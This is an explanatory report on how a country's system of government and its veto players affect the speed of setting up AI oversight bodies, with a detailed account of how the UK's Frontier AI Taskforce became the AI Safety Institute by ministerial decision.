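# How a Country's System of Government Shapes the Speed of Building AI Oversight Bodies

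## Systems of government and kinds of oversight body

An AI oversight body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models, regulates the companies that build them, or does both. The United Kingdom and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and within a year five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies. Each government had to find legal authority, money and technical staff. How hard that is depends partly on the machinery of government, meaning a country's departments, agencies and offices and the rules for creating, moving and closing them. In some countries, a minister can open a new office on their own authority. In others, or for a more powerful body, a legislature, a second chamber, coalition partners or the member states of a union may have to agree first.

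### Westminster, presidential and consensus systems

In a Westminster system, which is parliamentary government on the British model, ministers normally command a majority in the lower house and can reorganise departments largely at will. In *Patterns of Democracy* (2012), the political scientist Arend Lijphart compared thirty-six democracies and took the United Kingdom as one of the purest cases of this system. The British cabinet consists of the leaders of a cohesive majority party, so it can usually stay in office and pass its bills. The House of Lords can delay money bills for a month and other bills for a year, but cannot stop them. A party can also win a majority of seats without a majority of votes, as Labour did in 2005, when it took 355 of 646 seats with 35.2 percent of the vote.

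Lijphart argues that this dominance comes from disciplined parties and a majority of seats, not from parliamentary government as such. Britain's minority Labour governments of the 1970s lost votes on important proposals far more often than majority governments did. A minister in such a government could still have opened a new office inside a department, but could not have relied on getting a new law passed.

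In a presidential system, voters elect a president and a legislature separately, and each holds powers the other needs. The United States is the leading example. Congress cannot vote a president out over policy, and the president cannot dissolve Congress. The president directs the departments and can order one of them to set up a new office, even against the advice of the cabinet, whose members are subordinates. But only Congress can pass a statute or grant money for the office.

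Consensus systems share power by design, through coalitions, strong second chambers, federal units or agreement among member states. In Switzerland, the largest parties share the seven seats of the national executive, both chambers of parliament have equal power over legislation, and the cantons keep wide powers. For Lijphart, the underlying difference is between government by a majority and government by as many people as possible. A consensus system also decides by majority, but its rules favour majorities larger than the bare minimum.

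### Why the three types do not form one scale

It is tempting to line these systems up from fast to slow. The labels answer different questions, however. "Presidential" and "parliamentary" describe how the head of government gets and keeps office. "Majoritarian" and "consensus" describe how widely power is shared, and a presidential country can fall on either side of that line. (Lijphart uses "Westminster" as another word for "majoritarian"; here it has the narrower, British-model meaning.)

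Power-sharing comes in two forms. Lijphart examined ten features of each democracy and found that they fall into two largely unrelated clusters. The executives-parties dimension concerns how parties share power inside the same cabinet or chamber. It covers coalitions, the cabinet's hold over the legislature, the number of parties, the electoral system and the organisation of interest groups. The federal-unitary dimension concerns how power is divided among separate institutions. It covers federalism, the second chamber, the difficulty of amending the constitution, judicial review and the independence of the central bank. Both forms of power-sharing can increase the number of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before policy can change.

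Lijphart scores each of the thirty-six countries on both dimensions, in standard deviations from the group's average. The table uses his scores for 1981 to 2010, where a positive number means power is more widely shared and a negative number means it is more concentrated.

| | How the executive takes office | Executives-parties | Federal-unitary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | From parliament | −1.48 | −1.12 |
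| Canada | From parliament | −1.03 | 1.81 |
| Australia | From parliament | −0.65 | 1.58 |
| United States | Separate presidential election | −0.63 | 2.18 |
| South Korea | Separate presidential election | −1.29 | −0.10 |
| Germany | From parliament | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| Denmark | From parliament | 1.35 | −0.42 |
| Switzerland | Parliament elects a council for a fixed term | 1.67 | 1.59 |
| European Union | Member states nominate, Parliament approves | no score | no score |

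Only the United Kingdom is clearly majoritarian on both counts. Canada and Australia combine British-style cabinets with federal constitutions, and Lijphart treats Canada as the model case of that mixture. Australia fits the Westminster type less well than Canada because its elected Senate can block a government's bills, not just delay them. An Australian minister can set up an office about as freely as a British one but is much less certain of passing an act.

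The two presidential countries differ more than their shared label suggests. The United States has two strong chambers, powerful states and courts that can strike down laws. South Korea is a unitary country with a single chamber, so a president whose party controls the National Assembly faces few other obstacles, while a president facing a hostile Assembly can get very little through it. In these respects, the United States is closer to Canada and Australia than to South Korea, which shows how much the two dimensions leave out.

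Among the consensus cases, Germany shares power both among parties, since coalition governments are the norm, and with its states, which have their own federal chamber. Danish governments also usually depend on several parties, but Denmark is unitary and has one chamber, so once the parties agree, few others need to consent. Switzerland is neither parliamentary nor presidential, since its parliament elects the executive but cannot remove it during its four-year term. The European Union is not a state, but it comes close to the consensus model if one treats it as a federation. The Commission then resembles a cabinet, the European Parliament a lower house, and the Council, where national ministers sit, an upper house.

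*Patterns of Democracy* has been influential, but *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy*, a paper that draws mostly on the V-Dem database of political institutions, reports that the two dimensions appear only with Lijphart's own data. Similar indicators from other sources produce three or four dimensions, which change with the sample of countries. Bernauer and Vatter, in *Power concentration and power diffusion*, use data up to 2022 and four dimensions, measuring presidentialism and direct democracy separately from the other two. Taagepera, in *Arend Lijphart's Dimensions of Democracy*, finds a different weakness. The executives-parties features mostly follow from one another, but no constitution can set them directly. Constitution-writers can choose the federal-unitary features, but the logical connections among those are much looser. The scores are therefore a rough guide to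 how countries differ, but they are poor predictors of how long a particular body will take to build. For example, an independent central bank raises a country's federal-unitary score but has no obvious bearing on whether a minister can open an AI testing office.

Bernauer and Vatter cite the political scientist Manfred Schmidt's objection that majoritarian systems can change policy faster in a sudden crisis. Lijphart finds that majoritarian democracies do not govern more effectively overall, and that consensus democracies have a slightly better record. Both can be right, because Lijphart's evidence covers the results of government over many years, while Schmidt's point is about the first response to a shock. A government that decides it needs to test AI models soon is closer to the situation Schmidt describes.

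### Four kinds of body

The system of government matters more for some kinds of body than for others. The simplest kind is a unit inside a department, which has no legal existence of its own and acts in the minister's name. From the day it opens, it can use the department's existing powers to spend from the existing budget, hire under civil service rules, commission research, publish, and sign voluntary agreements with companies. It can compel companies to act only if the law already lets the department do so.

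An executive agency, in the British sense, is legally part of its department but has its own chief executive, accounts and targets. (American lawyers use the phrase for almost any part of the executive branch.) Ministers can normally create one without a new act of parliament. Its managers gain some freedom over daily business, but when the agency opens, its legal powers are still those of the department.

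A legislature creates a statutory agency by passing an act, and the agency usually has a legal identity separate from the department. It can employ people and make contracts itself, within the purposes that the act lists. Those purposes may be narrow, and the act need not give the agency any power over companies. The advantage is that a minister who dislikes the agency generally needs another act to abolish it, though the minister can still cut its funding or change its leadership.

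An independent regulator is also established by statute, and the law protects it from ministers' instructions in individual cases and gives it powers to demand information, set rules or impose penalties. It may have few functions when it opens. The British Parliament created Ofcom, the communications regulator, by an act of 2002 and gave it most of its functions by a second act in 2003.

Real bodies mix these forms. The American AI safety institute began as a unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a statutory agency inside the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office is a unit inside a department of the European Commission, but it enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Organisational form therefore does not determine how much power a body has, because even a unit inside a larger organisation can have strong powers if a law has given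 them to its parent.

### What AI safety institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the usual description. Its "first wave" consists of the British, American and Japanese institutes. In October 2024, all three were technical bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI policy in general, and none could regulate. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

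The institutes' main work is evaluation, in which staff give a model a range of tasks to find out what it can do in areas such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse. Pre-deployment testing means doing this before the developer releases the model. Araujo and colleagues write that the institutes also research better testing methods, work on standards, and cooperate with companies and other governments. They report critics' complaints that the institutes specialise too narrowly, that they duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to industry could affect their impartiality.

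The last complaint arises because a body without compulsory power has to ask the developer for access, and the developer can refuse or offer less than the tester wants. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that thorough evaluation may take more than sending a finished model questions and reading its answers. Testers may need to see inside the model or examine it before its final training. If they find something dangerous, they can tell the developer, inform ministers or publish their findings, but they cannot order the company to hold the model back.

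The same commentary contrasts the institutes with the EU AI Office, a regulator that can request information from model providers and apply sanctions. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, an autumn 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, suggests this double role could be a handicap, because companies may be warier of a tester that can also punish them. That is plausible, but relying on voluntary cooperation also has a drawback, since it gives the tester a reason to keep the company willing. The difference in set-up speed is clearer, because a government can start a voluntary testing programme with powers it already has, whereas authority to punish a company nearly always requires a law.

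### Five milestones

For these reasons, the time it takes to build an oversight body can be measured in several ways. A new body passes five milestones, not always in the same order.

An oversight body is announced when a government publicly commits to creating it. It is legally in being when the decision, order or act that creates it takes effect. It is funded when there is money it may lawfully spend, which can come later than a promise of money, or earlier than the body itself if the parent department already has some to spare. It is staffed when it has the people to do its main job. A body can have a director on its first day and still have nobody who can evaluate a model. The fifth milestone is compulsory power, which means a legal power, already in force, to make a company hand over information, allow testing or change its conduct. This power can take effect later than the act that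 grants it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

A country's constitution affects some of these steps more than others. Almost any head of government can announce a body, and many can create a small one. Funding it may require the legislature's consent, and giving it compulsory powers usually does. Hiring often depends less on the constitution than on pay, security checks and civil service rules. A British unit and an American one may therefore take a similar amount of time to open and face different obstacles only later.

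The measured time to reach a milestone depends on the starting date. CFG counted the days that the British, American and European bodies took to recruit technical leaders after announcing their senior leadership. By day 74, the American institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, while the EU AI Office still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist after more than 104 days. Counting instead from each body's announcement and funding puts the AI Office a further 40 days behind the American institute and a further 80 behind the British one. However, the AI Office was the only one of the three backed by a regulatory law, and the two that hired faster had no power to compel companies.

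## Counting whose agreement is needed

Anyone who wants to build an oversight body must first work out who has to agree to it, and this changes from one milestone to the next. The order in which they act also matters, because a chamber that must wait for another to finish adds more time than one that can work alongside it.

Some of those who object to a bill can only delay it. In late 2002, the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, passed the first two bills in a set of labour reforms, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, vetoed both. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) quotes a report from the time that said one of the bills could still become law after a second vote in the Bundestag because it did not require the Bundesrat's approval. The Bundesrat could therefore block one bill but only delay the other.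 A government can sometimes draft a bill so that objectors can only delay it.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory of veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and extended it in *Veto Players* (2002). Some veto players, such as the president, House and Senate in the United States, get their position from the constitution. Others are the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis counts both kinds, which lets him compare countries that otherwise look quite different. The 2002 book classes the United States and Italy as having many veto players, and Britain and Greece as having one. In the EU, a law needs the agreement of the Council, the Parliament and usually the Commission.

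The next step is to identify the proposals that every veto player would prefer to the current policy. Tsebelis calls this set the winset of the status quo. If it is large, big changes are possible, and if it is empty, the policy cannot change. Its size depends on the number of veto players, the distance between their preferences and the cohesion of each player.

An invented example shows how the number of parties and the distance between them interact. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much power an AI oversight body has, the current level is 2, and each party in a coalition accepts any proposal closer to its own ideal than 2 is. Party A's ideal is 4, so it accepts anything between 2 and 6. Party B's ideal is 8, so it accepts anything above 2. Together, they can agree on any level between 2 and 6. If Party C joins with an ideal of 5, it accepts anything between 2 and 8, which includes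 everything A and B could already agree on, so the range stays the same. Tsebelis calls this absorption. On a single scale, a player whose ideal lies between those of the others adds no constraint, so only the two most extreme players matter. If C's ideal were 3 instead, the range would shrink to between 2 and 4, and if it were 1, the three parties could not agree on any increase.

The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. Party A would propose 4, Party B would propose something just under 6, and each would accept the other's proposal. Tsebelis argues that the government usually has the advantage of writing the proposal in parliamentary systems, and the legislature has it in presidential ones. An American president who wants a strong oversight law therefore starts from a weaker position than a British prime minister, even if Congress broadly agrees.

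Tsebelis expects cohesion within veto players to make change harder when several of them have to agree. A chamber whose members disagree among themselves can form different majorities for different proposals, which gives the proposer more ways to win its consent than a tightly disciplined party would allow. However, a disciplined party that governs alone can do largely as it likes.

Veto player theory is about whether policy can change, not whether anyone wants it to or how long it takes. Many veto players who want very different things are enough to keep policy roughly where it is, but a single veto player may also choose to leave it there. For example, a British majority government that sees no need for an AI law can go for years without passing one.

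### What the tests found

Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Tsebelis examined laws on working time and conditions in Western Europe and found that countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but most were minor. If the same holds for AI, a divided legislature might readily add a small duty to an existing agency but fail to create a new regulator.

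Angelova and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used country reports to identify about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in thirteen Western European countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, and counted how many each government introduced per year. The ideological distance between coalition parties had no measurable effect across all governments, but it did have an effect in minimal winning cabinets, which lose their majority if any party leaves. The predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year in the most united of these cabinets to about 14 in the most divided.

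This difference makes sense because an oversized coalition can pass a bill without one of its partners, while a minority government needs votes from outside. The parties that hold ministries are therefore not always the ones whose agreement is needed. Earlier studies that Angelova and colleagues review also disagree. Becher found that veto players constrained labour-market reforms in twenty democracies, but Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of international labour conventions.

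However, Angelova and colleagues tested the effect of coalitions more than that of constitutions. Their main model compared each country with itself over time, which removed the influence of fixed features such as a strong second chamber, and their sample did not include the United States. Their study therefore does not show whether Westminster systems act faster than presidential ones.

### From consents to months

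Even a correct list of veto players does not translate directly into time. Consider a toy example in which each consent has a one-in-three chance of arriving in any month, independently of the others. One consent then takes 3 months on average. If a body needs three, and the government can seek each one only after the last has arrived, the average is 9 months. If it can seek all three in parallel, it has to wait only for the slowest, which takes about 5 months. (The chance that all three have arrived by the end of month *n* is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)³. Adding up the chances that at least one is still missing, from *n* = 0 onwards, gives 5.02.)

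| Consents required | Average wait in sequence | Average wait in parallel | Done within six months, in sequence | Done within six months, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 9 months | 5.0 months | 32% | 76% |
| 6 | 18 months | 6.5 months | 0.1% | 58% |

Getting six approvals at the same time is faster than getting three one after another. A country with many veto players may therefore lose little time if they can all consider a proposal at once, but a lot if each waits for the previous one to decide.

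In practice, the required consents are rarely independent. A package deal can settle several at once, so getting three may take no longer than getting one. Tsebelis leaves such deals out of his theory because almost any outcome becomes acceptable once players can trade support across issues. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) observes that even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different parts of a policy. For example, one party might accept strict testing rules for AI models in return for deciding where the new agency is placed.

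The monthly chance of agreement also changes over time. Negotiators often hold out until a deadline is close and then settle within days, so the date of the deadline can matter more than the number of negotiators. Crises and elections also change everyone's incentives at the same time. Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and about a fifth fewer in election years. In the toy example, a crisis that doubled every monthly chance would cut the wait for three consents in sequence from 9 months to 4.5, and the wait for one from 3 months to 1.5. The country with more veto players would still be slower, but by 3 months instead of 6.

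Obstacles can also overlap for a long time and then weaken together. Freier argues in *The political economy of Germany's "Agenda 2010" reforms* that organised interests, the federal structure and divisions within the federal government blocked German labour and welfare reform at different times between 1983 and 2002. In 2003 all three weakened, and the government passed far-reaching changes. An average waiting time would have been a poor guide to the speed of reform in either period, and it would be no guide at all where one veto player prefers the current policy, because that player may never agree to change it.

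### Easy to build, easy to undo

If a government needs few others to agree before it can create an agency, later governments will need few to agree before they can close it. Moe and Caldwell (1994) centred their comparison of Britain and the United States on this point in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*. In Britain, the majority party can give an agency the structure it wants, without many procedural rules, and the agency can work effectively as a result. But the next majority is free to repeal the founding law, so detailed protections in that law offer little security. The founders have to rely on informal means instead, such as the agency's reputation or winning the support of potential opponents.

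An American law has to get past both chambers and the president, and interest groups can fight it at each stage. Because everyone involved knows that whatever passes will be hard to change, they bargain over the agency's structure and write detailed rules to bind their successors. Altintas and Marin (2004), in *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System*, summarise the result as an agency burdened with red tape whose rules are nevertheless likely to last. That could be a particular problem for AI oversight, because a law that fixes which models a body may test, and how, might be out of date well before Congress agrees to amend it.

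Moe and Caldwell compare just two countries, Britain and the United States. Tsebelis notes that these countries also differ in their party discipline, courts and civil services, so it is hard to tell which difference causes what. Altintas and Marin argue that the pattern reverses elsewhere. They say Latin American presidents often control policy so fully that they can create institutions quickly and their successors can overturn them just as quickly, while coalition governments in south-eastern Europe find reforms harder to agree on and harder to reverse. By their reasoning, a South Korean president with a majority in the National Assembly should resemble a British prime minister more than an American president.

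Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, questions whether separating powers reduces legislation. In the model, dividing power makes a law harder to pass but also harder to repeal, which makes passing it more worthwhile. Suppose that passing a bill takes a party as much effort as three years of the law's benefits are worth. The effort is worthwhile if the party expects the law to last ten years, but not if it expects its rivals to repeal it after two. Either the added difficulty or the added incentive can be stronger, so a separated system may go through long quiet periods and then pass sweeping, one-sided laws when a single party controls every branch. Congress's average speed would then be a worse guide to how soon it acts on AI oversight than whether one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency when the question comes up.

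### Predictions about speed and permanence

These arguments imply different things for different ways of creating a body.

| Route | Who normally has to agree to create it | Who normally has to agree to end it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision by a minister or president | The minister or president | Their successor | Fast to create and easy to undo in every system |
| Act passed by a single-party Westminster majority | The governing party | The next governing party | Fairly fast and fairly easy to undo |
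| Act of Congress | House, Senate and president | House, Senate and president | Slow unless one party controls all three, but durable |
| Law negotiated among coalition parties or EU institutions | Every party or institution whose votes are essential | The parties or institutions whose votes are essential at that time | Slow when they disagree, but durable |

If this is right, the system of government should affect how quickly a body gets compulsory power much more than how quickly it opens. How a body was set up should also predict its survival better than which country it is in. An American unit that rests only on an executive decision should be about as vulnerable to closure as a British one, even though Moe and Caldwell expect American laws to last. And a coalition whose parties hold similar views on AI should be able to legislate about as fast as a single-party government.

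Altintas and Marin also expect presidents to wait until the end of their term before handing a policy to an independent body, because they would lose control by doing so earlier. They expect coalition leaders to do it at the start, because those leaders cannot be sure how long their government will last.

### Bypassing the formal list, and the people missing from it

Governments can avoid most formal veto players by creating a body administratively, and they reorganise themselves often. *The politics of government reorganization in Western Europe* (Fleischer, 2022) found that governments in Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom adjusted their internal structure all the time between 1980 and 2013, especially when a new cabinet's ideology differed sharply from the last one's. *The Political Dynamics of Portfolio Design in European Democracies* reports that nine Western European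 countries changed the division of responsibilities among ministers about once a year on average, so power-sharing evidently does not prevent this kind of change.

Bäck, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies*, note that running a ministry gives a party better information and more influence over what the government proposes. Coalition partners might therefore object to a new AI unit because of which party's ministry would run it, even if they like the idea.

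American presidents can also act without Congress, although the political scientists Keith Whittington and Daniel Carpenter consider their unilateral powers weak compared with those of chief executives elsewhere. Stephenson cites a contrary argument that a divided legislature struggles to resist a president who acts alone. The disagreement hardly matters for a small testing unit, since opening one inside a department takes little power.

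A formal count also leaves out people who have no constitutional veto but can still hold up a project. A finance ministry can withhold money. A department that already deals with AI can refuse to give up its responsibilities, and the agency chosen as host can be slow to provide staff or office space. Every system has informal veto players of this sort, and they make the formal differences matter less. In the toy example, a country that needs four consents in parallel takes about 2.6 months longer than a country that needs one. If both also need three informal consents, the gap falls to about 1.3 months. (In sequence, the gap remains 9 months, although it becomes a smaller share of the total.)

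A head of government can usually overrule informal veto players, unlike formal ones. For example, a prime minister can tell two departments to stop arguing over who will run an AI institute, whereas a president cannot simply overrule the Senate on a bill. The delay that informal veto players cause therefore depends heavily on how much attention the head of government gives the project.

Adding informal players to the list also carries a risk, because a researcher who can add them after the fact can explain almost any delay. Ganghof discusses a British government that made concessions on pension reform despite its formal power. Bonoli explained the concessions by treating parts of the British executive as separate veto players. Ganghof replies that ministers may have learned that their plan would cost too much economically or lose them too many votes at the next election. A claim that a finance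 ministry or host agency held up an AI body therefore needs evidence of what it wanted and what it could withhold.

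## Setting up a body by ministerial decision in Westminster systems

A British prime minister can set up a body to test AI models without asking Parliament first. The prime minister picks a department to host it, the department hires people and signs contracts, and the body opens when ministers choose. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute this way in 2023, as it had earlier done with its cyber security centre and its pandemic agency. Canada and Australia each started a public health agency by executive decision and gave the agency a statute about two years later.

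### The prime minister's control of departments

The prime minister decides which departments exist and what each one does. The Institute for Government notes in *Machinery of government changes* that creating or abolishing ministerial roles requires no prior approval from Parliament, unlike in many other countries. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak used this power to abolish two departments and create three, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which became the AI institute's first home.

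Some reorganisations need a legal instrument called a transfer of functions order. Under the UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975*, such an order can move functions from one minister to another, or dissolve a department and share out its work. Both Houses must approve in advance any order that formally dissolves a department. Most reorganisations only move functions, and their orders stand unless either House votes to annul them. The prime minister usually announces the change first and lays the order afterwards.

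Many changes need no order, because acts of Parliament generally give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. According to the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee's *Eighth Report*, ministers can move such powers between secretaries of state without an order, though they may want one to transfer property and liabilities. They need an order if the act names a particular minister, such as the Lord Chancellor. A new AI testing unit has no statutory powers to move, so it does not need even this light procedure.

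### The Crown's common-law powers

A new unit still needs a lawful basis for its work. British ministers can draw on acts of Parliament, the royal prerogative (historic powers of the Crown, such as making treaties) and the common law, which treats the Crown as a legal person that can own property, employ people and make contracts. A testing unit without its own act can do most of its work under these common-law powers.

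Officials have long traced their view of these powers to a memorandum of 2 November 1945 by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief drafter of bills. Ram advised that a statutory corporation has only the powers that statute gives it, while a minister acts for the Crown and can use any power the Crown has unless a statute rules it out. The government first published the memorandum in 2003. In a written answer to Parliament that year (Hansard, 2003), Baroness Scotland accepted that there were limits to how far ministers should rely on non-statutory authority.

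By then, Whitehall had built a broader claim on Ram's advice, known as the "Ram doctrine". The Treasury told the House of Lords Constitution Committee, in evidence for its 2013 report *The pre-emption of Parliament*, that under this doctrine ministers can do anything a private individual can do unless legislation limits them. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, told the committee that Ram had never written this and called the Whitehall version "a fabrication". The Attorney General thought ministers' powers went further than some critics allowed, but agreed that public law, human rights and financial propriety restrict them. The committee pointed out that ministers, unlike private individuals, spend public money. It concluded that the doctrine was inaccurate and that the government should stop using the phrase.

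The courts have been more lenient with ministers. In *ex parte C*, the health secretary had kept a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, without statutory authority. The Court of Appeal held that this was lawful because a private person could have kept a similar list and keeping it did not in itself interfere with anyone's rights. In 2008 the same court let ministers begin reorganising local government before Parliament had passed the relevant act. In that case, Lord Justice Carnwath doubted the earlier ruling and thought that ministers could act without statutory authority only for the public benefit and for identifiably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Richards expressly declined to endorse these remarks, so it remains unsettled whether those limits apply.

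An institute that tests models with the developers' permission should be lawful on either view, because private laboratories do similar work and finding out whether a new technology endangers the public is plainly a governmental purpose. Problems could arise if the institute acted like a regulator before Parliament had created one. For example, if it published a warning that drove away a developer's customers, the developer could ask a court to decide whether the institute had acted rationally and fairly. Sir Jeffrey Jowell, another of the committee's witnesses, argued that ministers may not use common-law powers ahead of a bill to disturb the rights or significant interests of the people the bill is meant to affect.

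### Executive agency status

Ministers who want some distance between themselves and a new body can make it an executive agency, which normally needs no act of Parliament. *Executive Agencies*, the Cabinet Office's guide for departments, states that the staff remain civil servants of the department. The chief executive answers to the minister for the agency's performance and to the department's top official for its money. A framework document sets out who is responsible for what, and the department must consult the Treasury if it wants to deviate from the standard model.

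No outside body can veto any of this, but the government's internal approval process is demanding. Under the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, published in 2018, a department may propose a new agency only as a last resort. It must show that the work needs outside technical expertise, political impartiality or independence from ministers in establishing facts. Before announcing anything, it must also write a full business case and win approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending. The process has twelve steps, and one rule requires new bodies to locate at least 60 miles from central London unless they have an unequivocal business need to be there. In March 2026, a minister confirmed that the process had not changed since July 2024, in a parliamentary answer published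 as the Cabinet Office's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026).

These rules do not apply to a new team inside an existing department. Before officials can propose an agency, they must consider doing the work in-house or through a temporary body lasting less than three years. A minister in a hurry therefore has good reason to start with a taskforce. The Institute for Government calls the last-resort rule a distraction at best, and argues that it has led governments to choose less effective ways of delivering services and to abolish useful bodies.

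### When legislation becomes unavoidable

The clearest limit is that the common law does not let ministers force a company to hand over an AI model or delay its release, just as a private person could not. Ministers also cannot use common-law powers in an area that a statute already covers. For instance, if Parliament had set up a testing scheme, a minister could not avoid its procedures by running a separate scheme.

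Spending rules set a softer limit. The House of Lords Constitution Committee noted that the government needs legal authority both to act and to spend. Under a 1932 concordat between the Treasury and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, functions that continue for years and cost significant sums should normally have specific statutory authority. The concordat is an understanding rather than a statute, so it pushes the government to legislate for a growing body but sets no firm deadline.

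Ministers also normally need an act of Parliament to give a public body its own legal identity. A royal charter can do this too, but the Cabinet Office considers charters unacceptable in most cases because they deny Parliament control. Independence is harder still to create by ministerial decision, because even if a minister promises not to interfere with an institute's findings, the next minister can withdraw the promise.

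Needing an act of parliament changes the order of work as well as who must agree. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook Part 2.1* tells departments to have any necessary legislation in place before they start on the project plan for a new arm's-length body. A unit inside a department can hire and test while ministers are still deciding whether to legislate.

### From taskforce to AI Safety Institute

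In April 2023 Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT.) Donelan's department, DSIT, was about two months old. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and a broad mission to make advanced AI safe, find uses for it in public services and strengthen British capabilities.

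The prime minister's office stayed closely involved in the project. In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn, and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and Donelan. Sunak also announced that the leading AI companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, which an ordinary team in a new department would probably have struggled to get. Ministers later renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

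The last steps took a week. On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Four days later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report that covered preparations for the summit and the need for a home for AI safety research. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and the institute launched as the summit closed on 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine dated Sunak's announcement to his closing speech that day, but Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) dates it to 26 October.

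That update was a letter to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Donelan sent it on launch day with the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government also presented the paper to Parliament for information, not for a vote.

Very little changed in law on 2 November. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board moved with them. Recruitment of a chief executive had not yet begun. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that DSIT kept the work on public services and British capabilities, which left the institute with safety research and testing. The institute was still part of DSIT, so the change amounted to a narrower remit, a new name and a promise of permanence.

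The institute launched a week after it was announced, but that gap overstates how quickly it was set up, because the government had been building the team for months. The launch came just over six months after the taskforce was announced, which is still quick for a body doing work that no government had done before.

The summit explains some of that speed. It gave ministers a fixed date by which they would want something to show foreign governments and the heads of AI companies. It cannot explain the original decision to build a testing team, because the taskforce came first. It probably determined when the taskforce became an institute and kept the prime minister's attention on the project until then.

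The first products appeared at the summit, which the taskforce opened with demonstrations of AI risks. The government had published a discussion paper on the subject shortly before. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed partnerships with the American institute and the government of Singapore. The institute's first task was to prepare to test the powerful models that companies were expected to release in 2024. The institute also agreed to house the secretariat for an international report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

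In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. On 9 February 2024 it published its approach to evaluations, in which it also reported that it had partnered with 22 organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). According to its founding paper, the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

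### Merging existing bodies: the NCSC and UKHSA

Unlike the taskforce, which began with a nearly empty office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began with several existing teams. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced it in November 2015 in a speech at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it opened in October 2016. It combined GCHQ's information security arm with the national computer emergency response team, a cyber assessment centre and the cyber work of the agency that protected national infrastructure.

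The government put the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside GCHQ. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 had already given GCHQ the job of advising the government and other approved organisations on protecting information, so the NCSC could start under an existing law. It also gained experienced staff with security clearance, but it was meant to work openly with business and its parent organisation was secretive. An AI institute in GCHQ would have faced the same trade-off, with easier access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks but perhaps more suspicion from academics and foreign companies.

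The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) was formed through a much harder merger. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that a new body would replace Public Health England. It would combine that agency's health protection work with NHS Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, both set up only months earlier. UKHSA was established in April 2021 and took over fully that October, when Public Health England closed. Both were executive agencies, so ministers could close one and open the other without an act of Parliament.

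The reorganisation ran through the pandemic's second winter, while the people it affected were still responding to the virus. It also split up Public Health England's remit, moving work on problems such as smoking and obesity elsewhere. The Institute for Government blames the closure partly on a prejudice against "quangos", a common British term for public bodies at arm's length from ministers.

The merger's cost is hard to separate from pandemic spending, since Test and Trace alone had a two-year budget of up to £37 billion, but other reorganisations give a rough idea. The Institute for Government puts the upfront cost of a new policy department or mid-sized merger at about £15 million on average, and warns that lost productivity can cost far more. The Department for Work and Pensions, an outlier, cost about £170 million to create, mainly because its staff got a more generous pay settlement.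 A senior official who helped set up the business department in 2016 said the department took around two years to work properly as one organisation.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies for Parliament, could not give an opinion on the UK Health Security Agency's accounts for 2021–22 because the agency had too little evidence to support them. A small AI institute could have the same problem on a smaller scale if ministers merged it with other bodies in a crisis, although it would not inherit a testing programme worth billions, as the agency did. Combining contracts, pay scales and computer systems takes about as long whether or not Parliament has to approve the merger.

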